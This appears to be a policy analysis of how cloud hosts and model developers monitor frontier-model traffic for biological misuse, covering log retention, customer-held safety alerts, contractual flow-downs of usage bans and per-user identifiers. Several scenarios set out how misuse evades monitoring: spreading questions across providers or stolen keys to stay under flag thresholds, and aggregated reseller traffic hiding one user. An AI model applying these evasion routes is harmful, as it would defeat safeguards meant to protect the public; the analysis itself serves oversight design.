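Cloud hosts differ in how much of the traffic to OpenAI's models they keep. Google keeps all traffic to the OpenAI models it lists as Advanced AI. AWS keeps only what a classifier flags, and eligible customers can ask it to keep nothing. If someone's requests all looked like ordinary science and the classifier flagged none of them, Google would have the full series and AWS would have kept none of it.

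Microsoft also stores less than Google. When its software detects signs of abuse, it may select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review. An AI model usually reviews the sample without storing the text, and Microsoft employees review it when the automated result isn't certain enough. Microsoft states that OpenAI has no access to customers' prompts or answers, so OpenAI cannot search them for patterns itself.

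Customers with especially sensitive data can apply for modified abuse monitoring, under the same eligibility rules as for turning off Azure's filters. If Microsoft approves, it no longer stores prompts for its staff to review. Software may still check each request as it arrives. If it finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft can restrict access or ask the customer to accept human review again. Microsoft concedes that detection may be less accurate without human review.

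Even the standard monitoring may not catch much biological misuse. Its scores draw on the content classifiers, and Azure's main filter categories don't include biology. Unless Microsoft also runs a biology classifier that it doesn't describe, a customer could ask a series of calm technical questions about a pathogen and still have a score close to zero.

### Does Google share prompts with Anthropic?

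Google and Anthropic tell customers different things about where their data goes. Google says customers must enable sharing of prompts and answers with Anthropic before they can use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. In its setup instructions for Fable 5, Google Cloud repeats the requirement for each location where the customer uses the model and cites Anthropic's terms as the reason. Anthropic tells customers that retained data stays in Google's cloud. The addendum covers only storage and review by Google and does not mention Anthropic.

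These statements are compatible if "sharing" means that Anthropic's software analyses the text where Google stores it, much as Farris suggested for Bedrock. Google supports this reading in its description of the Advanced AI tier, where it says that both Google and the developers run automated tools on the logged data. In that case, Anthropic could look for patterns in Fable traffic on Google Cloud without copying the data.

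The sharing requirement could also be out of date. It names only the two models from the June launch, although Google's current list covers all versions of Fable and Mythos, and AWS has since dropped its equivalent rule. The first explanation fits better, because the description of the whole tier includes the developers' tools. But the documents don't make clear whether Anthropic's staff can read flagged text on Google Cloud, or whether Anthropic can combine that text with traffic from its own API.

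### One customer, three logs

Suppose a company uses Fable 5.2 through Bedrock, the Google-managed service and Anthropic's own API, perhaps because no single service always has enough capacity. One of its employees asks a question every day for 60 days, and the company's software sends the questions to the three services in turn. Together the questions amount to a project that a reviewer would want to stop, though no single question reveals much. Automated monitoring flags every fifth question. Assume that each provider reviews any account with five flags in 30 days, a threshold invented for this example.

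On day 60, the logs look like this:

| Log | Whose name is on it | Questions from the last 30 days | Flags from the last 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | An AWS account | 10 | 2 |
| Google | A Google Cloud project | 10 | 2 |
| Anthropic | An Anthropic workspace | 10 | 2 |
| All three combined | Nobody has this log | 30 | 6 |

The combined log would pass the threshold, but each separate log falls well short of it. Anthropic might also have kept two older flagged questions from its own API, which would bring its total to four. The other questions from the first month are gone from all three logs. If Anthropic's tools run on Google's log, Anthropic might connect two of the three logs, but it would first have to recognise that the Google project and its own workspace belong to the same customer.

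The logs may not identify the employee either, because the requests arrive under the company's account. A reviewer would have to pick out one person's ten questions from perhaps thousands that other employees sent.

The company itself has the best view. It sent all 60 questions through its software and probably knows who asked them. Google Cloud recommends that customers turn on their own 30-day logging of Claude requests to track misuse by their users. This is sensible for an honest company with one suspicious employee, but it doesn't help if the company is a front for the project, or if it resells access and doesn't care who its customers are.

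Who can see the pattern depends more on the choice of service than on the choice of cloud. If the company had bought Claude Platform on AWS and the Anthropic-managed version on Google Cloud, it could have kept paying through the same two clouds, but Anthropic would have processed all the requests. If Anthropic connected the accounts, it would have all 30 recent questions and six flags together.

### What the companies can tell each other

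The companies could fill some of these gaps without exchanging prompts. For example, AWS could tell Anthropic that an account had two biology flags this month, and Anthropic could add them to its own count.

Under its May 2026 terms, AWS may share information about a customer's use of a model with the model's developer, as long as the information doesn't include the customer's content. That would seem to allow AWS to send a count of flags, but AWS does not commit to sending one. It is also unclear whether the harmful-content notices from 2024 continue. The August 2025 version of Anthropic's terms for Bedrock, reproduced in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, no longer mentions them in its section on customer content.

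In June 2026, AWS added a clause that lets it share certain request metadata with Anthropic. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) gives the purpose as identifying which Anthropic products, such as its coding tool Claude Code, the requests came from. That would help Anthropic count users of its products, but it wouldn't show that a customer keeps triggering the biology filter.

Anthropic can also ask customers directly about their use and identity. AWS bills customers for Claude on Bedrock but lists Anthropic as the legal seller, and customers accept Anthropic's terms, which require them to answer reasonable requests for this information. Their answers could help Anthropic establish that a Bedrock account and an API workspace belong to the same company, but without a signal from AWS, Anthropic may never have a reason to ask.

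The terms for Claude Platform on AWS allow AWS to tell Anthropic about a customer's use of the service and allow Anthropic to send account and usage information back. This is the clearest two-way channel among the routes, but Anthropic needs it least here because it already processes the prompts.

Microsoft's rule against sharing customers' prompts with OpenAI would still allow it to warn OpenAI without including prompt text, but its monitoring documents don't describe such warnings. The most substantial channel between a cloud platform and a model developer may be on Google Cloud, if Anthropic's tools do run on the text stored there.

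The cloud providers seem to have no channel for alerting one another to misuse. None of the three describes doing so, and Google's addendum might hinder it, since it limits the use of stored prompts to ensuring safe and compliant use in relation to the customer's project. When AWS or Microsoft finds a problem, it emails the customer and may eventually suspend access. Google may also contact the customer before suspending access. This gives an honest application builder a chance to find the user responsible, but it also warns a dishonest customer, who may still have accounts elsewhere.

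A shared warning system would need a common way to identify customers, such as a verified company name, because the clouds use different account identifiers. Anthropic's biology classifier also blocks a lot of legitimate work, so a vaccine laboratory with many flags on one cloud could come under suspicion on all of them. Sharing only cases that a human reviewer had confirmed would reduce this risk but miss the employee in the example, whose two flags on each service never reached a reviewer.

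Sending abuse reports to a central body has a precedent. When AWS detects apparent child sexual abuse material on Bedrock, it may report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US organisation that can receive reports from many companies. Such material is illegal in itself and usually much easier to recognise than a dangerous series of biology questions. AWS's abuse-detection page lists no outside body for reports of biological misuse.

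## When the customer holds the monitoring data

Anthropic's 30-day storage rule made its most capable models hard to use for many regulated companies, such as banks and law firms, that can't let outsiders hold or read their data. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic announced an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the customer stores its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, software searches them for patterns of misuse, and the alerts go to the customer's security staff. The company whose employees wrote the prompts then decides whether a pattern is innocent.

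### How the monitoring works

Suppose a bank uses Fable 5.2 under EFS. Its prompts and answers go into storage it rents from Amazon or Google, and after the transfer neither Anthropic nor the cloud provider keeps a copy, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*. The bank decides who can open the files, logs each access and encrypts the text with its own keys. Customers can't use their own keys under Google's standard monitoring of Claude, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*.

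Software then analyses a rolling window of the bank's traffic. Anthropic says the software looks for several things, including attempts to develop biological or offensive cyber capabilities and signs of stolen or leaked credentials. A bank can keep its own text for years, so EFS could in principle catch a three-month project that a 30-day log would not fully cover. That also requires a long enough window, and Anthropic did not give the window's length in its announcement.

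When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates an alert that Anthropic calls a "Safety Case" (unrelated to the structured safety arguments of the same name). The bank's security team can collect the alert from storage or feed it into the system that gathers its other security alerts. According to Pogorelec, the alert contains no prompts or answers, so a reviewer has to check the bank's own files to see what the employee asked.

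Even when the customer holds the encryption keys, the monitoring software must be able to read the text to find patterns. The customer usually gives a service permission to use the keys and can withdraw it later. The promise that no outsider reads the text therefore depends on access controls that admit the software but not staff. Anthropic did not say in its announcement what happens if a customer withdraws permission or deletes its files early. It could cut off that customer's access to the model, much as AWS already rejects calls to Fable from accounts with the wrong retention setting.

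Anthropic runs the software on its own platforms. On Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, the cloud provider runs it and the data stays in that provider's environment. Wells Fargo's security chief praised an arrangement in which the bank keeps its data "while Anthropic operates the detection", but that wouldn't describe a bank that buys Claude through Bedrock.

Under EFS, staff at Anthropic and the cloud providers can't review the text, though there may be exceptions. Eight members of a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks helped define "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look", as the group's president, Scott DePasquale, put it in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Anthropic did not list those conditions in its announcement. Its older zero-retention agreements let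 it store text where needed to comply with the law or combat misuse, and it may have kept a similar right under EFS.

### The rollout and the December deadline

EFS entered public beta on November 23, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Zero data retention with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is now in beta* (2026). Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe had been evaluating it privately. The beta covers Anthropic's own platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Bedrock and Google Cloud, with Microsoft Foundry to follow. Anthropic still has to confirm that each organisation is eligible.

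Until EFS is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with zero data retention, but only for their own internal business applications. Anthropic didn't set an end date for this in September, but AWS's interim arrangement on Bedrock ends on December 31. In documentation that predates the beta, AWS told these customers that after that date it would store all their Fable traffic for up to 30 days.

Bedrock customers therefore have 38 days, from the start of the public beta to the deadline, to set up storage, keys and permissions and find people to handle the alerts. A bank that isn't ready would presumably have to accept AWS's storage and staff review or stop using Fable, unless AWS extends the deadline.

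The interim arrangement also weakens safety, because it leaves no stored text to search for up to four months of these customers' Fable traffic. Anthropic may have judged that these customers were unlikely to misuse the model.

### OpenAI's alternative

OpenAI had previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, on August 19. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's storage rule, which EFS had not yet relaxed. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that customers keep their text on infrastructure they control while automated systems look for patterns across related requests. OpenAI was also developing a version in which OpenAI stores the text, encrypted with keys that only the customer has.

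OpenAI did not mention biology, but one of its examples, people who disguise threats as routine research, fits biological misuse well. The company planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that until the paper appeared, nobody outside the company could check that the system finds patterns without staff reading the text.

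The customer gets the full alert. The most important difference from EFS is that OpenAI also gets the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to take action against the account.

| | EFS where Anthropic is the host | EFS on Bedrock and Google-managed Claude | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | Customer's cloud account | Customer's cloud account | Customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's storage under the customer's keys |
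| Who runs the software | Anthropic | AWS or Google | OpenAI |
| What the customer receives | Alert without prompts or answers | Alert without prompts or answers | Full alert |
| What the developer receives | Real-time classifier results; unclear whether it also gets the alerts | Possibly nothing | Category and severity of the alert |

OpenAI could therefore suspend a customer that ignored its own alerts. But it would have to act on a label like "biology, severe" without knowing what anyone had typed, and that label could easily be wrong at a vaccine company. Customers can appeal and choose to share the relevant text. An innocent company would often have good reason to share it, although confidentiality rules might prevent that.

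### Why let customers review themselves?

Anthropic's case for customer review begins with the strict rules on who may read regulated companies' privileged legal documents, non-public financial information and drug-safety reports. The companies' own reviewers already have the training and clearance to read them. This is the best-supported part of the argument, because many of these companies would otherwise have no outside review at all. They would stay on older models, or use Fable under an exemption with nobody looking for patterns.

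Customers also know their staff. A reviewer at AWS sees an account number and a series of technical questions. The customer can find out whether the questions came from someone in the vaccine group, whose manager can confirm the project, or from someone in accounts payable. Anthropic acknowledges that human reviewers are still useful for confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms after an automated flag, and much of the information they need is in the customer's personnel records.

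Holding the monitoring data doesn't make a customer a good judge of biology. A drug company has people who can tell whether a question makes sense for a stated project, but it will also get more false alarms, and its security team may learn to dismiss them. A bank has few or no biologists, but it may not need them, because hardly anyone there has a professional reason to ask about modifying pathogens.

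The argument also depends on customers wanting to find misuse. This is plausible for stolen credentials and insider threats, which companies already spend money to detect. Biological misuse, however, would mostly harm the public. A company would want the employee to stop, because it would worry about lawsuits and damage to its reputation, but it might also prefer that nobody outside heard about it.

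All of this assumes that the customer isn't the one misusing the model. Customer review works very differently if the customer is, and Anthropic didn't discuss that possibility in its announcement.

### A rogue employee at a bank

Suppose a bank employee spends six weeks asking Fable about the steps of a biological weapons project, in questions ordinary enough to pass the real-time classifier. The monitoring software detects the pattern and alerts the bank. The bank's security team finds the questions, traces them to the employee and suspends his access the same day, whereas AWS could only have suspended the whole bank's account.

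EFS works well here if the bank logs which employee sent each request and someone reads the alerts. It works less well if the employee who sent a flagged request is one of the few people who handle alerts. The bank can reduce that risk by having two people review each alert and by keeping access logs that neither can edit. Anthropic follows a similar standard for the text it stores under its default rules, limiting access to a small set of approved reviewers and keeping a tamper-proof record of each access.

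But the bank can only remove him from its own systems. Firing him without telling anyone solves the bank's problem, but he can then open an account with another service, where he starts with no record. The risk to the public is therefore roughly the same as before.

### Stolen credentials

Now suppose an outsider steals one of the bank's API keys and uses it for the same project. The bank has strong reasons to stop this, since the thief is running up its bill and may be able to reach its data. It can also spot signs of the theft, such as requests made at odd hours, from unfamiliar locations or on subjects unrelated to banking, and can cut off the thief's access by cancelling the key. Customer review probably works best in this case, because the bank's interests and the public's are nearly the same.

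A thief with keys from several companies could exploit this arrangement by splitting his questions among them, so that perhaps no single company has enough text to trigger an alert. Anthropic's software could in principle compare traffic from different customers, but Anthropic doesn't describe doing this, and customers who wanted their data kept separate might well object.

A thief with an administrator's cloud credentials would be a more serious problem, because he might be able to read the alerts about himself or delete the stored text before the software analysed it. Keeping the monitoring files in a separate account with different administrators would make this harder.

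### A malicious customer

In the hardest case, the customer's owners are running the weapons project themselves, so the alerts go to the people they are about. The owners can ignore the alerts and use them to learn which behaviour the software detects. They also control the stored text and the keys. Customer review doesn't help in this case, and may be slightly worse than having no alerts.

What remains is whatever doesn't depend on the customer, mainly refusal training and the real-time classifiers, and ordinary-looking research questions can get through both.

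Anthropic seems to address this by restricting who is eligible. Organisations request access through a form called *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, in which Anthropic warns that completing it does not guarantee access. AWS leaves eligibility for zero retention on Claude models to Anthropic, and Google requires the developer's approval. The customers Anthropic has named are mostly large, well-known companies with their own regulators. Wells Fargo, for example, is very unlikely to be developing a pathogen, and an eligibility check should also keep out a newly registered shell company.

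This makes malicious customers rarer, but it doesn't help anyone detect those that get through. A biotech firm with real products and real scientists would be much better cover than a bank, and it could pass an honest check. Ownership can also change after approval, and a government could pressure a company within its reach. As Anthropic expands EFS beyond its first hundred or so partners, it will know less about each new applicant unless it spends more on checking.

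Some products built on Claude may extend interim zero retention to their own eligible business customers, under terms agreed with Anthropic. Anthropic is also working to support such products under EFS. If the maker of the research application joined, Anthropic would have to vet each biotech firm that uses it or rely on the maker to do so.

One way to limit the problem would be to let the customer review most misuse but send a copy of every biological alert to someone outside the company. OpenAI's design suggests that a developer can receive a useful signal without the text. The drawback is that vaccine and drug companies would have to explain many false alarms.

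### What the developer and host still learn

When Anthropic hosts the model under a zero-retention agreement, it still keeps the results of its safety classifiers so that it can enforce its usage policy. It could see, for example, that an account had triggered the biology classifier forty times, but not what anyone had asked. It would miss a project whose individual questions never triggered the classifier, unless it also receives the EFS alerts. Anthropic says these alerts go directly to the customer but doesn't say whether it keeps a copy.

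On Bedrock and the Google-managed service, the cloud provider's software produces the alert. Neither Amazon nor Google appears to have promised to send Anthropic even a count of these alerts, and the same is true of the real-time classifier's flags. Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw interim zero retention from a customer in response to misuse, but it can do so only if it learns of the misuse.

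When announcing these systems, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI asked customers to report a confirmed biological alert to the developer, the host or an authority. Anthropic wrote only that the customer's "people take it from there". OpenAI mentioned a legal duty to report only for apparent child sexual abuse material, and it keeps images flagged as such even under zero retention.

A statute could impose a duty that the companies' own documents don't. But if it applied only to developers, it might accomplish little under EFS, because Anthropic might never learn that a customer had confirmed an alert. Only the bank is certain to know. Anthropic could partly fix this by contract, requiring customers to tell it within a few days whether they had confirmed a biological alert and what they had done about the user. Customers wouldn't have to hand over any prompts, but their lawyers might still resist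 putting such an admission in writing, and a malicious customer would lie.

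## Passing usage rules down the chain by contract

A company that buys Claude directly from Anthropic has accepted Anthropic's rules, but the scientist using the research application probably hasn't, and she may never have seen a document with Anthropic's name on it. A ban on biological weapons work binds her only if someone puts it in a contract that she or her employer accepts.

Companies can pass usage rules down the chain through a flow-down, a contract duty that each party must impose on the next. In its terms for Claude on Google's cloud, Anthropic (2024) required customers to follow its usage policy and to make "reasonable efforts to ensure the same" of their own customers and users.

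Through incorporation by reference, a contract can make a separate document binding without reproducing its text, often in whatever version is current. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* incorporates the usage policy this way, and Anthropic can generally change the terms on 30 days' notice. A customer that signed in 2025 therefore has to obey a weapons clause that Anthropic wrote in 2026.

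Third-party beneficiary rights let a company enforce a contract that it didn't sign. For example, if a reseller's contract with a laboratory names Google as a beneficiary, Google can hold the laboratory to its promises. AWS (2026) rules out such rights in its customer agreement, except in connection with indemnities (promises to cover another party's legal costs and damages). In its May 2026 service terms, however, AWS lets Microsoft enforce the rules for Microsoft software on one AWS hosting service. AWS gives model developers no such right in its Bedrock terms, but Anthropic hardly needs one against Bedrock customers, because they accept Anthropic's own terms when they use Claude.

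### Where the ban on biological weapons appears

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the most specific wording. It prohibits using Claude to design, produce, acquire, test or "plan the deployment of" biological weapons. A separate clause prohibits modifying, designing or testing biological agents to "adjust or optimize" properties such as how deadly or transmissible they are.

The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. It replaced a version that had applied since September 2025, as announced in Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* (2025). Anthropic's earlier wording, preserved in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, mentioned modifications only as part of developing a weapon, while the new clause on modifying agents doesn't contain the word "weapon".

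That could cause trouble for legitimate researchers. A scientist who weakens a virus to make a vaccine is adjusting its virulence, which the clause prohibits if read literally. The clause is under a heading about weapons, so Anthropic probably doesn't mean to ban vaccine work, and it offers verified life scientists adjusted safeguards. But its weapons rules have no explicit exception for biology research like the one for security research in its hacking rules. A vaccine laboratory therefore has to rely on Anthropic's interpretation, or on the terms that come with verification.

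Anthropic addresses the policy to everyone who sends requests to its models, including customers of cloud providers and authorized resellers, and to the end users of products built on Claude. It may agree to different restrictions with some government customers. Addressing a policy to someone doesn't by itself create a contract with them. If the research application's terms never mention the policy, Anthropic's classifier can still block the scientist's questions and Anthropic can still take action against the application builder, but it would have a much weaker claim that the scientist had broken a promise.

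AWS's own rules are less specific. Its policy for all its AI services, including other companies' models, prohibits harming people and intentionally getting around safety filters (AWS, 2025). The policy mentions weapons only to prohibit using AI for a lethal function without human control, and it doesn't mention biology. Customers must also follow AWS's general acceptable-use policy and the law, which in many countries makes developing a biological weapon a crime.

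On Bedrock, the specific ban therefore comes from the developer. AWS requires customers who use another company's model to accept the terms for that model, which for Claude include Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic also requires customers on a marketplace to comply with the marketplace provider's policies. A Bedrock customer that breaks one company's rules has probably also broken its contract with the other. This gives AWS a reason to act on Anthropic's rules as well as its own. AWS may use automated tools to look for violations of a developer's policies, and it can suspend a customer that breaks them or doesn't answer its questions.

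Microsoft takes a similar approach to models it hosts for other publishers. Its *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, written for the older version of its Foundry portal, makes the customer's use subject to the model's licence terms. Microsoft may give the publisher a customer's contact details and usage volume, but not prompts or answers. The publisher could ask customers about their work, but it would have little idea which ones to ask.

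Google's Advanced AI Safety Addendum doesn't name biological weapons either. Google Cloud describes what its reviewers look for by referring to its Acceptable Use Policy, its Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy and any other contract terms "such as use restrictions". That last phrase is broad enough to include Anthropic's usage policy.

### How applications pass the rules on

Application builders often link to other companies' terms instead of writing their own. For models that Hyland, which sells document-management software, gets through Bedrock, Hyland's *Third Party* (2026) applies AWS's service terms and, where applicable, the model developer's terms on AWS's website. If the model is Claude, a Hyland customer has to go from Hyland's page to AWS's page and then to Anthropic's usage policy to find the words "biological weapons".

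Linking keeps the ban up to date. An application builder that linked to Anthropic's policy would have the new weapons clause automatically, while one that copied the earlier clause into its own terms would now have a different ban from Anthropic's. But people bound by the rules may not notice when the rules change. ConductAtlas counted 13 material changes to AWS's service terms in 115 days, although those terms cover all of AWS's services and most of the changes probably had nothing to do with biology. Important details can also move out of the contract. In September, ConductAtlas found that AWS's terms now referred customers to its service documentation for the consent that certain Anthropic models require.

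Some builders go further and have customers accept the developer's whole contract. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* records three software agreements in which the customer agrees to follow "the most current version" of Anthropic's commercial terms. Anthropic wrote those terms for businesses that use its services directly, so some duties make little sense for someone who only uses the finished application. It is also unclear whether Anthropic could enforce the customer's promise, because the clause makes Anthropic's terms part of the builder's agreement without naming the company as a beneficiary.

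Resellers can pass on the developer's contract almost unchanged. Carahsoft, which sells technology to US government agencies, publishes a version of Anthropic's commercial terms with some clauses adjusted for federal customers. This version still requires customers and their users to follow the usage policy.

An application that offers several models may have different rules for each. The AI company Oxen.ai lists the developers' terms in its *AI Policy*: Anthropic's usage policy for Claude, Meta's acceptable-use policy for Llama, and the MIT License for DeepSeek. The MIT License does not restrict how people use the software. Unless the application builder adds its own ban, a user could avoid Anthropic's weapons clause by choosing another model.

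### Covered Models and the cloud provider's promise of confidentiality

For Covered Models, Anthropic also requires customers on Bedrock and the Google-managed service to confirm to their cloud provider that Anthropic may process their data on their behalf.

The likely reason is that cloud providers promise confidentiality. AWS tells customers that it won't disclose their content to third parties unless the law requires it. Sending prompts to Anthropic without the customer's permission could break that promise. AWS has since stopped sending Fable text to Anthropic, but the duty remains in Anthropic's terms and would matter again if AWS resumed.

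Anthropic also disclaims responsibility for marketplace platforms in the same document, which is normal for a company whose product depends on someone else's service. But a customer would have trouble using these terms to hold Anthropic to account if AWS were slow to install a new version of the biology classifier. Because the terms are written for customers, they also don't show what AWS has promised Anthropic about installing updates.

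### Google's resale clause

Google's addendum has the clearest current flow-down clause. It applies when a Google partner resells or supplies Advanced AI models, such as Claude Fable, to a "Non-TOS Customer", apparently a customer that contracts with the partner and hasn't accepted Google's own terms of service. The clause requires the partner's contract to impose obligations "equivalent to those in this Addendum" and to give Google and its affiliates "enforceable third party beneficiary rights".

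Suppose a consultancy resells Fable to a vaccine laboratory. In its contract with the consultancy, the laboratory has to agree to let Google store and review its prompts and the model's answers. If the laboratory later complains that Google's staff read confidential research, Google can enforce that agreement directly.

This clause passes down the addendum's terms, which are mainly a consent to monitoring and don't include a list of prohibited uses. The laboratory must therefore accept storage and review, but the ban on weapons work has to reach it through Google's other policies or Anthropic's. The addendum also doesn't require the consultancy to verify the laboratory's identity, keep records of individual users or report suspicious ones, so it gives the consultancy no such duties to pass on.

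It is unclear how many companies down the chain the clause reaches. Google applies it to the partner's contract with its customer. If that customer is an application builder, Google doesn't state that the builder must get the same consent from the users who buy its product. A lawyer could argue that "equivalent" obligations include the obligation to bind the next company. But Google put that obligation in a section that applies only to partners, so an ordinary customer that accepts the addendum directly doesn't have it.

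Whether the addendum applies also depends on the model. Google Cloud applies it to Claude Opus 4.7 and later, and to Sonnet 5 and later, only when a customer uses them under Anthropic's cybersecurity verification programme. A partner that supplies Opus 5 outside that programme to a biology laboratory has no terms to pass on under this clause. This is consistent with Anthropic's view that weaker models need fewer safeguards, but a reseller's contract could include Google's monitoring terms for one model and omit them for another.

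Google can also make private exceptions. The current version, dated July 30, 2026, requires customers to accept the addendum "unless otherwise agreed in writing by Google", a phrase that was not in an earlier version. A large reseller could therefore have negotiated looser or stricter terms without anyone outside the two companies knowing.

### What a usage clause can do

The most practical benefit is that a company can cut off a customer quickly. Under its commercial terms, Anthropic may suspend access if it reasonably believes a customer or any of the customer's users is violating the usage policy, without first proving the violation. It accepts no liability for the customer's losses. Without such a clause, a company that cut off a drug developer over a series of questions that turned out to be innocent could face a claim for breach of contract, so it might hesitate to act.

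A company may have a contractual right to suspend a customer but be unable to do it without the host. Anthropic's 2024 terms for Google's cloud, like those for Bedrock, let Anthropic require the host to suspend a customer. Under the August 2025 terms for Bedrock that AWS publishes, Anthropic "may suspend" access itself, but AWS runs the service, so Anthropic presumably still has to ask AWS to do it.

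Usage clauses also shift legal costs to the application builder. For most breaches of contract, the builder would owe Anthropic at most the amount it paid Anthropic over the past year. But if someone sues Anthropic because one of the builder's users violated the usage policy, the builder has to defend Anthropic and pay any judgment, with no limit. The main exception is for claims arising from Anthropic's own misconduct, violations of law or breach of the agreement. AWS requires a similar indemnity for claims about how the builder's end users use AWS services, so a builder on Bedrock could owe both companies for the same incident.

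These indemnities would be worth very little after a biological attack. A builder with $5 million in assets can pay at most $5 million, whether the victims' losses are $50 million or $50 billion. The threat of bankruptcy gives the builder some reason to be careful, but no additional financial reason to guard against the larger disaster. The indemnity also doesn't stop victims from suing Anthropic or AWS, because the victims never agreed to the contract.

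Finally, these clauses oblige customers to cooperate. AWS and Anthropic can both ask customers how they intend to use a model. The answers can help a reviewer who is looking into unusual activity tell a vaccine project from a weapons project, but they don't help detect that activity.

Other developers require more. Cohere, a Canadian developer, offers its models on Bedrock under terms that treat a user's breach as the customer's own, according to AWS's copy of them. The customer must notify Cohere immediately and follow its instructions, which may include cutting off the user. Anthropic's standard terms require a customer to report a compromised account, but not a user who has broken the usage policy. The bank with the rogue employee could therefore decide not to report him without breaking those terms, as long as Anthropic didn't ask.

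### A reseller that signs everything and checks nothing

Suppose a Google partner supplies Fable to a second company, which resells it to individual researchers under its own brand with everyone's approval. The reseller has signed every document it received, and its website repeats Anthropic's ban on biological weapons word for word. It accepts any email address and payment card, and sends all its users' requests through one account without ever reviewing them. One of its users then spends a month on a weapons project.

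Whether the reseller has broken its contract depends on the contract's wording. The table applies clauses from several companies' terms to the same reseller, though a real reseller would be bound by only some of them.

| Duty | Where the wording comes from | Has the reseller broken it? |
|---|---|---|
| Put equivalent terms in customers' contracts | Google's addendum | No |
| Make reasonable efforts to ensure that users comply | Anthropic's 2024 terms for Google's cloud | Yes, from its first day |
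| Ensure that users only use the model as the policy allows | Anthropic's current terms, in effect | Yes, once the project starts |
| Suspend a user after becoming aware of a violation | AWS's customer agreement | No, because it never becomes aware |
| Notify the developer immediately of a user's breach | Cohere's terms for Bedrock | Yes, without knowing it |
| Answer reasonable requests for information | Anthropic's current terms | Not unless someone asks and it refuses |

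The AWS duty gives the reseller a reason not to review its users' requests, since it has to suspend the user and lose the income only if it finds the project. AWS still holds the reseller responsible for what its users do, but that only matters after someone else has discovered the misuse.

The "reasonable efforts" wording Anthropic asked for in 2024 would have been more useful against this reseller than its current wording, which seems stricter. Under the older wording, Anthropic could have asked what the reseller did to check its users and treated the answer, "nothing", as a breach before anyone misused the model. The current terms say that "Customer and its Users" may only use the service in compliance with them, so a reseller can't excuse a violation by showing that it tried hard to prevent it. But the breach now comes only with the misuse, and someone has to detect that before Anthropic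 can act on it. Anthropic can also end the contract for any reason on 30 days' notice, but a reseller that expects no questions has little reason to start checking its users.

During the month, the contracts don't help anyone find the user. Anthropic's classifier may block some of his questions, and Google's software may find a pattern in the stored traffic, but both would work just as well if the reseller had consented only to the storage. If Google does find a pattern, it asks the partner, which asks the reseller, which has only an email address and a card number. Google can then suspend the project, but that also cuts off the reseller's other users.

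Anthropic and AWS both prohibit resale in their standard terms, though Anthropic allows resale it has expressly approved. As a condition of approval, Anthropic could require resellers to conduct identity checks, give each user a separate identifier, and report suspected biological misuse. The identifier would be especially useful because it would let Google pick out one person's requests from the reseller's combined traffic. Anthropic may already set such conditions in private agreements with resellers, but its standard terms contain none.

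### Audits and enforcement

A reseller's promise to check its users is more useful if someone can verify it. Neither Anthropic's commercial terms nor Google's addendum gives the respective company a right to inspect a reseller's records or systems. The closest substitute is Anthropic's right to ask reasonable questions, which a careless reseller could answer with a copy of its written policy.

The contracts also make enforcement hard to observe from outside. Anthropic sends most disputes to arbitration in San Francisco or, for European customers, Dublin. AWS also requires arbitration for many customers, including those who contract with its US company. Arbitration is usually private, and companies can suspend an account without going to a tribunal. Court records are therefore a poor guide to how often companies enforce these clauses, and none of the terms include figures on suspensions. Anthropic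 has described some of its enforcement, including its bans on the reseller platform whose operator soon came back.

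## Aggregators, application builders and unofficial resellers

A host usually knows which customer account sent a request, but thousands of people may share that account. Suppose the maker of the research application sends all 5,000 users' questions through one account. The biology classifier flags an ordinary user about once every 50 days, so the account produces about 100 flags a day. If one user is working on a weapon and triggers the classifier four times a day, the host sees about 104 flags instead of 100, which is well within normal daily variation. If the host could tell the users apart, this one would stand out within a week, with 28 flags when most users had none.

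The host could stop him by suspending the account, but that would also cut off the other 4,999 users. An aggregator can make this problem worse because it may combine the traffic of many application builders, each with its own users.

Early proposals for monitoring AI services didn't have to deal with this. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) suggested that cloud companies look for misuse in the usage records they already kept for billing. Its main example was facial recognition, where a very high request rate might mean that a customer was running mass surveillance. Monitoring the account makes sense in that case because the customer's whole application is the problem. A biological weapons project, however, might involve only a few dozen questions from one user of a legitimate application.

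### Telling users apart

The main remedy is an end-user identifier, a string of characters that the application attaches to every request from the same person. OpenAI calls its version a safety identifier. Its *Safety best practices* advises application builders to create one by hashing the user's name or email address, which means running it through a function that is hard to reverse. OpenAI can then see that two requests came from the same user without learning who that is. For visitors who haven't logged in, the builder can send a session identifier instead.

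OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains how the company uses these identifiers. OpenAI sorts requests by risk. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach the high-risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it ends the organisation's access to the model. With identifiers, OpenAI can act against one user instead. It may hold back that user's answers while it runs more checks, and if it is highly confident that the user broke its rules, it blocks the identifier completely. OpenAI mentions suspicious biological and chemical activity as grounds for restricting or blocking an identifier.

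OpenAI cannot currently unblock an identifier. A vaccine researcher whom OpenAI blocked by mistake would therefore need a new identifier from the application builder. But OpenAI also asks builders to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. The builder will often have to decide which blocked users should get a new identifier, even though it may know much less about biology than OpenAI does.

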